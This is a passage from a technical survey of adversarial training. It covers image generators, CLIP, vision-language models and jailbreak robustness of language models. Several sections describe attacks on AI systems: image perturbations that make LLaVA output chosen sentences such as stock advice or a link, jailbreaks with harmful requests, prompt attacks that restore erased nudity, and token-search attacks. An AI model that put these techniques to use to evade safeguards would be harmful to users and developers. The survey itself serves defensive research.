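In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) generated pictures with an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier that had gone through PGD training. Their program makes a picture of a chosen class as follows.

1. Fit a normal distribution to the pixels of that class's training pictures and draw a random picture from it. This gives a coloured blur.
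2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the chosen class with respect to the pixels.
3. Move the picture a fixed distance in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. If the picture is now further from its starting point than the budget allows, bring it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the picture has had 60 gradient steps.

This is a targeted PGD attack with an unusually large budget. For CIFAR-10, the l2 budget was 0.5 in training but 30 here, more than half the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one.

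On an ordinary network, the same procedure raises the class score through changes that look like faint noise. The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues suggests why. In that task, following the ordinary classifier's gradient slightly changes each of the many weak features, while following the robust classifier's gradient changes the strong one. In photographs, the strong features are things people can see, such as a zebra's stripes. *MAGIC* (2022) cites two other explanations: adversarial training may teach the network more high-level features, or it may keep the gradients closer to the directions in which real pictures vary.

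The table compares the results with those of two generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained to make pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The inception score (IS) is higher when Inception, a standard classifier, assigns each picture to a class with high confidence and the pictures cover many classes. As in the previous section, a lower FID means better pictures.

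| Pictures | IS, CIFAR-10 | IS, ImageNet | FID, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| real training pictures | 11.2 | 331.9 | – |
| BigGAN | 9.22 | 233.1 | 7.4 |
| WGAN-GP | 8.4 | 11.6 | – |
| robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 | 36.0 |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier beat BigGAN, the best generator of the time, on inception score but did much worse on FID. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples. These transfer between networks, so they also raise Inception's confidence, which inflates the inception score. FID is therefore the better guide here. Even so, the pictures are surprisingly good for a classifier with only 45% accuracy on ImageNet.

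The same classifier can fill in missing parts of a picture or sharpen a blurry one if the loss also penalises unwanted changes. But it can add only features it has learned. One network trained to distinguish horses from zebras apparently associated "horse" with blue sky, and failed to turn zebras into convincing horses.

### Logits as energies

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed how the logits of any classifier can also define a score for how likely a picture is. Adding the same number to all the logits does not affect the class probabilities. Grathwohl and colleagues used this unused freedom to define the energy of a picture x:

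E(x) = −ln( e^Z₁ + e^Z₂ + … + e^Z_C ),

where Z₁ to Z_C are the logits of the C classes. The model treats a picture as more likely when its energy is lower, with a probability density proportional to e^(−E(x)). For the cat picture in the opening section, the sum is 19.94 and the energy is −2.99. Adding 10 to every logit lowers the energy to −12.99. The picture is then about 22,000 times as likely under the model, but cat still has a probability of 0.61.

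Ordinary training does nothing to make these energies meaningful. A joint energy-based model (JEM) therefore learns to raise the sum

ln p(y|x) + ln p(x).

The first term is the usual cross-entropy with its sign reversed. Training on the second term lowers the energy of real pictures and raises that of pictures the model generates. To generate a picture, the model starts from noise and repeatedly moves the pixels in the direction that lowers the energy, adding a little random noise at each step. Both terms train the same network, and *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses this to study how the two goals shape one set of features.

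On CIFAR-10, JEM reached 92.9% clean accuracy, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary network of similar design, and an FID of 38.4, compared with 25.5 for a GAN of the time. Its training is unstable, and *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models on CIFAR-10* (2026) gives this as the reason researchers are still looking for other ways to generate the training samples.

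Grathwohl and colleagues point out that JEM training resembles adversarial training. Both use gradient steps to make pictures that strongly affect some output of the network, then update the weights to reduce that effect. However, adversarial examples stay close to real pictures, while JEM's samples don't have to.

Two later papers combined the methods. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) found that the region of lowest energy in an ordinary robust classifier lies slightly away from the real picture. Training on pictures altered to have higher energy moved the lowest point to the real picture and improved the generated pictures. *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (2022) reports that adversarial training made a joint energy-based model more stable and robust, and improved its image-quality scores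 (IS and FID) on CIFAR-10.

### One network that classifies, resists attacks and generates

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, measured how much an attack changes a picture's energy. The average change was 10.18 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 5.93 for JEM, 1.46 for PGD training and 1.01 for TRADES. Accuracy under PGD attack rose in the same order, from 0.06% to 7.28%, 55.08% and 56.10%. This pattern is less surprising if the energy is that of a picture together with its true class, as in the paper's plots, because that energy is minus the true class's logit, which an attack tries to lower.

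Their method, EB-JDAT, tries to give real, attacked and generated pictures similar energies. It adds a third term to JEM training:

min over θ of the average over x of [ max over x′ of ( E(x′) − E(x) ) ].

The attack starts with a random change of up to 8/255 to the original picture, then takes five steps to raise the energy of the changed picture x′. The weight update then lowers the energy of x′ towards that of the original. A cross-entropy loss also trains the network to classify the attacked pictures.

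On CIFAR-10, the best version of EB-JDAT reached 90.39% clean accuracy, 66.30% accuracy under AutoAttack and an FID of 27.42, without extra training images. The paper's introduction gives 68.76% under AutoAttack, but its results table lists that figure as accuracy under 20-step PGD. With the same network design, Wang and colleagues reached 63.35% under AutoAttack using a million images generated by a diffusion model, and 54.37% without them. Jiang and colleagues estimate that training with the million images would take about 1,438 hours on one GPU, compared with 67 for EB-JDAT.

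The next table, for a slightly weaker version, shows what each part of the training contributed.

| Training terms | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | FID | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cross-entropy on attacked pictures | 88.95% | 62.96% | 173.53 | epoch 41 |
| with the energy of attacked pictures | 89.84% | 64.69% | 42.57 | none |
| with the energy of generated pictures too | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.67 | none |

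The energy terms stabilised training and turned the classifier into a usable generator, but they raised robust accuracy by less than two points. Jiang and colleagues call the first row standard adversarial training, yet its robust accuracy is more than eight points above the best that Wang and colleagues reached without extra images. Most of the high figure must therefore come from something else in the setup, either a real improvement or an evaluation that misses adversarial examples. Jiang and colleagues used only standard attacks, without adapting them to the defence, so their test cannot distinguish between the two.

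### Robust guidance for diffusion models

In classifier guidance, each denoising step of a diffusion model also moves the unfinished picture x_t along the gradient

s × ∇ ln p(y | x_t, t),

where y is the requested class, t indicates how much noise remains, and s sets the strength of the guidance. A larger s generally makes the pictures fit the class better but reduces their variety.

An ordinary classifier's gradients may guide an image generator poorly. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) cites a proof that a classifier's pixel gradients can change arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy. In adversarial training, the gradients do affect the loss, because they determine the adversarial images. Repeated steps along an ordinary classifier's gradients may also act as an attack on the Inception network used to compute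 FID, improving the score without improving the images.

Guidance begins when the picture is almost pure noise, so a robust classifier trained on clean pictures would not work here. Kawar and colleagues therefore added a random amount of noise to each ImageNet training picture and then attacked it with up to seven PGD steps, within an l2 budget of 0.5. They stopped each attack as soon as it fooled the classifier, because a full attack on a very noisy picture would have been too difficult for the network early in training.

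The new classifier guided an existing diffusion model that already took the class as an input. In the table, precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones.

| Guidance | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.70 | 0.65 | 5.91 |
| ordinary classifier | 0.78 | 0.59 | 2.97 |
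| robust classifier | 0.82 | 0.56 | 2.85 |

Guidance from the robust classifier made the images more realistic but less varied, and improved FID only slightly. The comparison used the best guidance strength for each classifier, 1 for the robust one and 0.5 for the ordinary one.

Because guidance can distort FID, a survey of human preferences is better evidence. Kawar and colleagues made 200 pairs of pictures, with one picture in each pair guided by a robust classifier and the other by an ordinary one, using the same class and starting noise. They asked people which picture was more realistic and closer to the description. People preferred robust guidance by a modest margin, with 40.4% of 5,018 answers favouring it, 32.4% favouring ordinary guidance, and the rest expressing no preference.

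Classifier-free guidance combines the diffusion model's predictions with and without the class, so it needs no classifier. Kawar and colleagues argue that a separate classifier is still useful because it lets a developer add new classes without retraining the diffusion model.

### Adversarial training for concept removal

Text-to-image models can produce nudity or imitate an artist's style, and developers sometimes want to remove such a concept from a trained model. One method, ESD, changes the noise estimate that the model makes when a prompt names the concept. The new target is

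e₀ − η × (e_c − e₀),

where e₀ is the original model's estimate for an empty prompt, e_c its estimate for the concept, and η the strength of removal. If e₀ is 0.3 and e_c is 0.5 for one value in the picture, and η is 1, the target is 0.1. The prompt now steers the picture away from the concept.

Removal often fails when someone deliberately alters the prompt. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, therefore added attacked prompts to the removal training. Their method, AdvUnlearn, solves two linked problems:

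- The attacker looks for a prompt c*, close to the original one, that makes the edited model's noise estimate match the original model's estimate for the concept.
- The developer changes the weights to minimise the removal loss on c*.

This is a looser version of the min-max objective, because the attacker and the developer use different losses. The attack changes the prompt instead of the picture. During training, it adjusts the vector of one extra token at the start of the prompt, taking 30 gradient steps for every weight update.

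The table gives results for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Attack success is the share of attacks that brought the removed content back, and FID measures the quality of pictures made from harmless prompts. The text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and the UNet uses these vectors to remove noise from the picture.

| Method | Part trained | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
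| original model | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | UNet | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial training | UNet | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | UNet | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Simply adding adversarial training to ESD made removal more robust but made unrelated pictures worse, much as PGD training lowers a classifier's clean accuracy. AdvUnlearn limits this damage with a second loss that keeps the model's noise estimates close to the original ones on 243 harmless prompts, such as "a photo of" an everyday object. The idea came from robust self-training, which uses extra unlabelled pictures.

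With the UNet, the extra loss removed most of the gain in robustness. Training the text encoder instead gave a much better balance between robustness and image quality. ESD on the text encoder resisted attacks even better, but it ruined the model for other uses, with an FID of 59.10. AdvUnlearn also made pictures match their prompts less closely, which FID does not measure. The score for this match fell from 0.311 to 0.290, compared with 0.302 for ordinary ESD.

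Removing Van Gogh's style was easier. Attack success fell to 2%, compared with 36% for ESD, and FID rose only from 16.70 to 16.96. But these figures depend on the attack, as they do for classifiers. The strongest of the four attacks tested succeeded 39.44% of the time for nudity and 28% for Van Gogh.

Here too, replacing the 30 attack steps with a single FGSM step saved time, cutting each update from 78.57 to 12.13 seconds, but attack success on nudity rose from 21.13% to 28.87%. Developers can also move the finished text encoder to another model without further training. The encoder worked well in the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.5, where attack success was 16.20%, but less well in DreamShaper, where attack success was 61.27%.

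### Normalised and spherical generators

Image generators have adopted constraints similar to hypersphere embedding, but to stabilise training. In *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2023) found that the weights and activations of a standard diffusion network grew throughout training.

Dividing each layer's output by the length of its weight vectors stopped the growth of the internal values, but the weights then grew faster. Because a weight vector's length no longer affects the output, the gradient is always at right angles to the vector, so every step makes it longer. A vector of length 1 that takes 100 such steps of 0.1 ends with a length of √2. Another step of 0.1 then turns it by about 0.07 radians instead of 0.1, so learning slows down unintentionally.

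Karras and colleagues therefore reset every weight vector to a fixed length before each training step, keeping it on a hypersphere. They also normalised the vectors that the network's attention layers compare, so that these layers compare them by their cosines. On ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels, dividing the outputs lowered FID from 6.96 to 3.75, and resetting the weights lowered it to 3.02. All their changes together lowered FID from 8.00 to 2.56.

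*Exploring Magnitude Preservation and Rotation Modulation in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) extends the approach to diffusion transformers and reports better training behaviour, though training took longer. In *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) also normalised weights and features, to stabilise networks that learn by trial and error.

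A second group of methods puts a picture's compressed code, called a latent, on a sphere. Many generators work with latents, which a separate decoder turns into pixels. In *Hyperspherical Latents Improve Continuous-Token Autoregressive Generation*, Ke and Xue (2025) studied generators that produce a picture piece by piece, with each piece feeding into the next. Variation in the lengths of the latents grows as generation proceeds and can ruin the picture. Ke and Xue held every input and output to a fixed length, and reached an FID of 1.34 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels.

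Three papers from 2026 use spheres in other ways:

- *Hyperspherical Autoencoder for High-Fidelity Image Reconstruction and Generation* (2026) found that the decoded picture depends mainly on the direction of the latents and hardly on their length. It trains a generator that moves from noise to a picture along the surface of spheres.
- *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (2026) projects the latents of an existing autoencoder onto a sphere without retraining its encoder.
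- *Image Generation with a Sphere Encoder* (2026) uses a spherical latent space to make pictures in a few steps.

These papers describe better pictures and easier or faster generation, but none of the results above measures resistance to an attacker. FID, for instance, scores pictures made under normal conditions. Fixing the length of a latent stops errors in length from passing from one piece of a picture to the next. An attacker could still change the latent's direction, which is also how attacks succeed against a classifier with normalised features.

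## Image encoders in vision-language models

Vision-language models keep their features on a sphere, as some image generators do with their latents. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the best-known of these models, CLIP, on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

### CLIP as a hypersphere classifier

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector with the same number of entries. It scales both vectors to length one, takes the cosine between them and multiplies it by a scale factor.

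CLIP is trained on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. The network computes the cosine between every image and every text in the batch and multiplies it by a learned scale. It is trained with cross-entropy to pick the right text for each image and the right image for each text. The scale starts at about 14, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because larger values made training unstable.

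To build a classifier, a developer writes a sentence such as "A photo of a cat" for each class and encodes the sentences with the text encoder. CLIP then returns the class whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training images from the new dataset. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled images.

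Radford and colleagues describe CLIP's final classification step as a linear classifier with normalised inputs, normalised weights, no bias and a temperature. A network with hypersphere embedding has the same output layer, except that it adds a margin. In CLIP, however, the text encoder produces the class weights, and training includes no adversarial attacks.

Suppose a picture's cosine similarity is 0.28 with the cat sentence and 0.25 with the dog sentence. At a scale of 100, the logits are 28 and 25, so CLIP gives cat a probability of 95%. To change the prediction, an attacker only has to overcome the 0.03 difference between the cosines.

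In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked a large version of CLIP on 13 zero-shot datasets with a perturbation limit of 2/255, half the usual limit for ImageNet. Average accuracy fell from 73.1% to 0.0%. As in the smaller classifiers, CLIP's normalised features gave no protection without adversarial training.

### The same attacker, with a language model behind the encoder

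LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, passes CLIP's features through a small connecting layer to a language model, which writes the answer. OpenFlamingo combines CLIP with a different language model. Both models use CLIP with its weights fixed.

The threat model for classifiers applies unchanged to these systems, because the attacker still alters pixels within a budget. The goal, however, may be a bad caption or one particular sentence instead of a wrong class. The attacker computes the loss on the words of the answer, follows its gradient back through the language model and the image encoder to the pixels, and projects each step back into the budget, as in PGD. Attacks on the text of the question need other methods, which the next section covers.

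Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA return six chosen sentences, including advice to sell one's stocks and a link to a website, using 25 altered pictures for each. With a perturbation size of 2/255, all 150 attempts succeeded. Someone could post such a picture online and mislead people who ask an assistant about it. The attack took 10,000 steps and was much less successful with 500, so a quick test would have made LLaVA look safer than it was.

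A small perturbation budget makes sense when the attacker has to hide the change from the user. It makes less sense for jailbreaks, where the attacker is often the user, who wants the model to answer a harmful request and has no reason to hide the change.

### Two ways to train the encoder

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, proposed text-guided contrastive adversarial training, or TeCoA. It is PGD training applied to CLIP's zero-shot classifier:

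min over φ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ of cross-entropy(cosines of φ(x′) with the class sentences, y) ].

Here φ is the image encoder and x′ is an attacked version of picture x. The text vectors stay fixed, much like the class centres of 2018. The paper reports an average gain of over 31 points in robust accuracy on ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets. *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2023) objects that TeCoA's developers had demonstrated its effectiveness only against extremely small changes.

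Schlarmann and colleagues point out two problems with the loss. It uses only the training set's classes, so features that matter for other classes can become distorted. It also depends only on cosines, so training can change the length of a feature vector arbitrarily. This doesn't affect a zero-shot classifier, which ignores length, but it can affect LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which use the features before normalisation.

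Their own method, FARE, needs neither labels nor the text encoder. With φ₀ as the original image encoder, the loss for a picture is

max over x′ of ‖φ(x′) − φ₀(x)‖².

This loss resembles the centre loss, except that each picture has its own centre, the vector that the original CLIP gave it. The unaltered picture is one of the permitted versions x′, so a low loss also keeps its features near that vector.

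Schlarmann and colleagues proved that the cosine between the image's features and any sentence's features then changes by at most 2/‖φ₀(x)‖ times the distance between the old and new image features. If the original image feature vector has length 10 and moves by 0.5, no cosine changes by more than 0.1. That is more than the gap of 0.03 in the cat example, so the bound guarantees the same answer only if the image features hardly move.

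Training both methods on ImageNet for two passes with ten PGD steps took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. The table gives average accuracy on the 13 zero-shot datasets.

| Encoder | Training budget | Clean | Attacked, 2/255 | Attacked, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original CLIP | – | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
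| TeCoA | 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

The attacks were Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and with the targeted difference-of-logits ratio, so flat output probabilities cannot explain these results. FARE's main advantage over TeCoA was its clean accuracy, which was about seven points higher. Its robust accuracy was similar to TeCoA's, but 6.5 points lower when networks trained at 2/255 were attacked at 4/255. TeCoA was clearly more robust on ImageNet, whose labels it had been trained on.

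### Captions and answers with a robust encoder

FARE keeps the features close to the originals, so a developer can put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining anything else. Schlarmann and colleagues did this with both kinds of encoder. The caption score in the table is CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The robust encoders in the table were trained at 4/255.

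| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

With FARE, LLaVA lost 11% of its caption score on clean pictures and well over half of the rest under attack. Its accuracy on questions about writing in clean pictures fell more, from 37.1% to 27.6%. FARE also made LLaVA report objects that were not there more often, though less often than TeCoA did.

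The robust encoders did much better against attacks that try to make the model produce an exact sentence. At 4/255, none of the 150 attempts succeeded against either robust encoder in the table. Forcing an exact sentence is far harder than spoiling a caption, so this result is compatible with the low caption scores. Images made to fool OpenFlamingo with the original CLIP also lowered LLaVA's caption score to 25.5, but the score stayed above 93 when LLaVA used any of the robust encoders.

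Schlarmann and colleagues tested jailbreaks with 40 harmful requests. LLaVA with the original encoder complied with 12 of them when the picture was unaltered and 24 when an attacker could change it by 16/255. With FARE, it complied with 13 and 15. At 64/255, it complied with 36 using the original encoder and 23 using FARE. The researchers call this test preliminary and warn that it may overstate robustness, since better attacks may follow.

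### Robust training at a larger scale

These results depend on the size of the encoder and its training set. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) tested a smaller CLIP given the same kinds of training on Tiny ImageNet. On a different set of 13 datasets, accuracy at 4/255 was only 8.5% with TeCoA and 4.1% with FARE.

Some work applies adversarial training during pre-training instead of fine-tuning. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) uses attacked images from the start of CLIP's training, so that the network learns to match them with their captions. The paper reports that light adversarial fine-tuning greatly lowers clean accuracy, while its own encoder keeps CLIP's zero-shot ability and makes LLaVA-type models more robust.

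*Robust-LLaVA* (2025) starts from robust classifiers instead and learns an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) from their features to CLIP's. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar map to compare two groups of encoders. The first group, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, was trained adversarially on web-scale images and text, then on ImageNet, and kept strong zero-shot performance. The second group, trained adversarially on ImageNet alone, transferred poorly and gave the combined model weaker robustness.

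*Robust-LLaVA* attributes the AdvXL encoders' better performance to the amount of adversarial training data and the use of CLIP's text encoder as a classifier during that training. The AdvXL encoders are also much larger than some of those they outperformed, so the comparison does not show how much each factor contributed.

Researchers are also working on more efficient fine-tuning. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes one method that keeps the network's predictions, instead of its features, close to those of the original CLIP, and another that keeps both close while training on captioned pictures from the web. The paper's own method uses the text encoder's responses to adjust, for each picture, the limit on how far features may drift.

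Robustness to small pixel changes does not make an image encoder robust in general. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested vision-language models on natural variations in images and found that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. However, *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that robust encoders matched human judgements of image similarity better than ordinary ones, even on clean images.

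### Correcting features on the sphere

Test-time defences try to correct the features of each input image without changing CLIP's weights. In *AGC*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) proposed Adaptive Geodesic Correction, which rotates the feature vector along a geodesic, the shortest path between two points on a sphere.

1. Make 32 copies of the picture, each with a random change of perspective, and compute their normalised features.
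2. Average these vectors and scale the result to length one. This is the anchor.
3. Compute dev, which is 1 minus the average cosine between the original features and the copies' features. Compute rel, the average cosine between pairs of copies, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
4. Set the step β = 0.45 + 1.8 × dev^0.9 × rel.
5. Turn the original features towards the anchor by β times the angle between them, and classify the result.

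A step of 1 ends at the anchor, and a larger step goes past it. A change of perspective should disrupt an attack more than it disrupts the picture's content. If the copies agree with each other but not with the original, the picture has probably been attacked. The table shows two invented cases.

| Case | Average cosine, original and copies | Average cosine between copies | Step β | Angle to the anchor | Turn |
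|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably clean | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 13° | 7° |
| probably attacked | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 48° | 56° |

Li and colleagues chose perspective changes because, of the alterations they compared, these moved the features of attacked images most directly towards the correct class. The correction needs no gradients and takes 9 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for CLIP alone.

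On eight datasets, a small CLIP with AGC had 56.7% clean accuracy and 82.9% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, the figures were 30.0% and 93.4%. The two figures under attack cannot be true robust accuracies, which never exceed clean accuracy because an attacker can always leave the images unchanged.

Su and Balogh had already seen the same oddity in their defence, ATAC, which also corrects CLIP's features using altered copies of the image. They explain that an untargeted attack pushes the features directly away from the true class. The direction of the push therefore indicates the true class, and the defence only has to reverse the push. The table shows ATAC's average accuracy on six datasets under different versions of PGD.

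| Attack | Accuracy with ATAC |
|---|---|
| untargeted, 4/255 | 81.4% |
| untargeted, 127.5/255 | 88.7% |
| untargeted, 4/255, stopped at the first error | 54.1% |
| targeted at a wrong class, 4/255 | 35.4% |

Accuracy rose when the budget grew about thirtyfold, which is close to one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. Su and Balogh then designed an adaptive attack that raises the loss of CLIP and ATAC together, averaged over the altered copies. On six other datasets, the attack lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 7.2%.

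Li and colleagues report no adaptive attack on AGC, so its robust accuracy is unknown. Their results suggest that they ran PGD against CLIP without the correction. *FPT-Noise* (2025) tests another such defence in the same way, assuming that attackers know CLIP's weights but not that a defence is in place. An adaptive attack on AGC should be feasible, since its steps have usable gradients and an attacker can average over the random changes of perspective.

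Earlier test-time defences for ordinary image classifiers give little reason for optimism. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) examined a range of them in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. None was significantly better than a fixed defence, and some weakened the underlying network.

A test-time defence can lose its advantage over a trained encoder when the attack is targeted. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports 60.3% accuracy for its test-time defence under untargeted PGD at 4/255, compared with 46.2% for FARE, a trained encoder. Under a targeted version of AutoAttack, the defence's accuracy fell to 45.0%, while FARE's was 46.3%.

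## Adversarial training of language models

A robust image encoder helps a vision-language model withstand altered pixels, but an attacker can also attack through text. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and adversarial training can help the models keep refusing during jailbreak attempts. Nearly every part of adversarial training needs changes before it works on text.

### What changes from pictures to text

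A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Raising a colour value from 120 to 121 makes a pixel slightly brighter, but tokens 120 and 121 may be unrelated. An attacker who can only type text therefore cannot take a small step along a gradient and has to search among whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt.

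Text also has no agreed budget like the 8/255 used for images, because the number of words changed is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence, while a complete rewording can preserve it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, point out that budgets make sense for images because the right answer depends on the picture, so replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack. A harmful answer is unwanted whatever the prompt was, so researchers nearly always let the attacker write anything. Some also let the attacker retrain the model, which nobody would allow for an image classifier because the attacker could train it to be wrong.

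Counting errors is harder too. A program can check whether a classifier returned "cat", but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement, which researchers usually leave to another language model. Rando and colleagues list several problems with such judges. Many count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. Attackers can also fool the judge. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful answers.

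Attacks on text take a lot of computation. R2D2 (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) searches for strings of tokens that make a harmful answer more likely. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues), published later that year, describes R2D2 as the first adversarial training to make language models more robust to a variety of attacks. One training example takes 2,565 forward passes through the network and five backward passes, whereas PGD training on CIFAR-10 needs seven of each.

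### From word vectors to continuous adversarial training

The first layer of a language model replaces each token with a vector, called its embedding. Vectors can change gradually, so gradient attacks work on them. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) applied such attacks to word embeddings while training a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time. Small changes to the words themselves would not have made sense, because the network received each word as a long list of zeros with a single 1.

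*Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function* (2020) explains that the attack by Miyato and colleagues approximates the loss near the word vectors by a linear function, so it needs only one gradient, like FGSM. Their purpose was different, however, because they wanted to prevent overfitting. They reported record accuracy on several text classification tasks. Later work on BERT and similar models changed vectors mostly for the same purpose.

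An altered vector generally matches no token, so nobody could type the attack. Xhonneux and colleagues asked whether training on such attacks would nevertheless protect a chat model against real text. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), minimises the sum of two losses:

average over (x, y, ŷ) of [ ln f(ŷ | x + δ) − ln f(y | x + δ) ] + average over (u, v) of [ −ln f(v | u) ].

Here f(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to answer y after prompt x. In the first loss, x is a harmful request, ŷ a harmful answer, and y a refusal, always "Sorry, I can't do that." In the second, u is an ordinary prompt and v a good answer to it. The attack δ adds a separate change to each token's vector, using ten gradient steps to make ŷ as likely as possible. Each change has length at most ε, which is 5% to 10% of the average length of a token vector. This is the min-max scheme of PGD training,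 except that the attack targets one particular answer.

If the model under attack gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.3 and the refusal 0.2, the first loss is ln 0.3 − ln 0.2 = 0.41. If training changes the probabilities to 0.001 and 0.9, the loss falls to −6.8. The loss could fall without limit as the harmful answer became less likely, so Xhonneux and colleagues added cut-offs that stop either part from dominating. The second loss is needed because a model can make the first very low by refusing everything.

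A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary prompts. It trains the model to raise the probability of the refusal relative to that of the harmful answer. The loss is lowest when the logarithm of this ratio has risen by 1/(2β) from its value in the original model. With β = 0.25, the target rise is 2, so the ratio should become about 7.4 times as large. Going beyond the target increases the loss, which keeps the model close to the original. A smaller β makes the model more robust but less useful.

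R2D2 needed a total of about 166 million passes through the network for its whole training run, compared with 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. The paper's headline 299-fold reduction is for CAPO relative to R2D2.

Training against vector attacks protected models against text attacks. Fine-tuning a small model in the same way but without attacks brought no robustness, so the vector attacks were responsible. Across the models that Xhonneux and colleagues compared, the loss under vector attacks correlated almost perfectly (0.99) with the loss under a token-search attack. But their reported p-value, 0.0075, is what four models would give, so this evidence is weak. Training with one-step attacks made CAPO about as robust as training with ten-step attacks, but reduced usefulness slightly more.

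They also found a fault in how researchers measured usefulness. Multiple-choice benchmarks usually leave out the chat template, the fixed text that marks a user's message, while safety tests include it. R2D2 did well on the benchmarks but refused "Tell me a story" in a chat. It answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and its refusals of harmful requests depended on the wording in a similar way. Most of the training requests were commands, and the model had learned to refuse commands.

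### Perturbing the hidden layers

Latent adversarial training moves the attack further into the network. In 2024, Casper and colleagues changed the activations of hidden layers so as to push the model away from the right output, without aiming at any particular wrong one. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a target. If f is the part of the network before the attacked layer and g the part after it, the attacker looks for the change δ that minimises

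L( g(f(x) + δ), ŷ ),

the loss on the harmful answer, and the developer then trains the model to refuse despite δ. Their reasoning was that fine-tuning often suppresses a harmful ability without removing it, and that later layers represent more abstract features, so an attack there may reach the ability more directly.

They changed four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own budget, and only at the positions of the prompt. In the jailbreak tests, they combined this with attacks on the token vectors. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B, with success rates for a token-search attack and for the most successful of six attacks.

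| Training | Exam questions (MMLU) | Harmless requests answered | Token-search attack | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 63.8% | 100% | 19.7% | 48.8% |
| refusal training | 63.9% | 100% | 3.9% | 14.3% |
| with vector and hidden-layer attacks | 61.3% | 99.8% | 0.9% | 6.8% |

No run on this model used vector attacks alone, so the table does not show what the hidden layers added. On Llama-2, the full method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes and about 36 times fewer processor hours.

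The success rates may be too high. Sheshadri and colleagues read the answers and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks the automatic judge had labelled successful had failed. But they could still jailbreak their best model by hand.

### Mixing rewordings with vector changes

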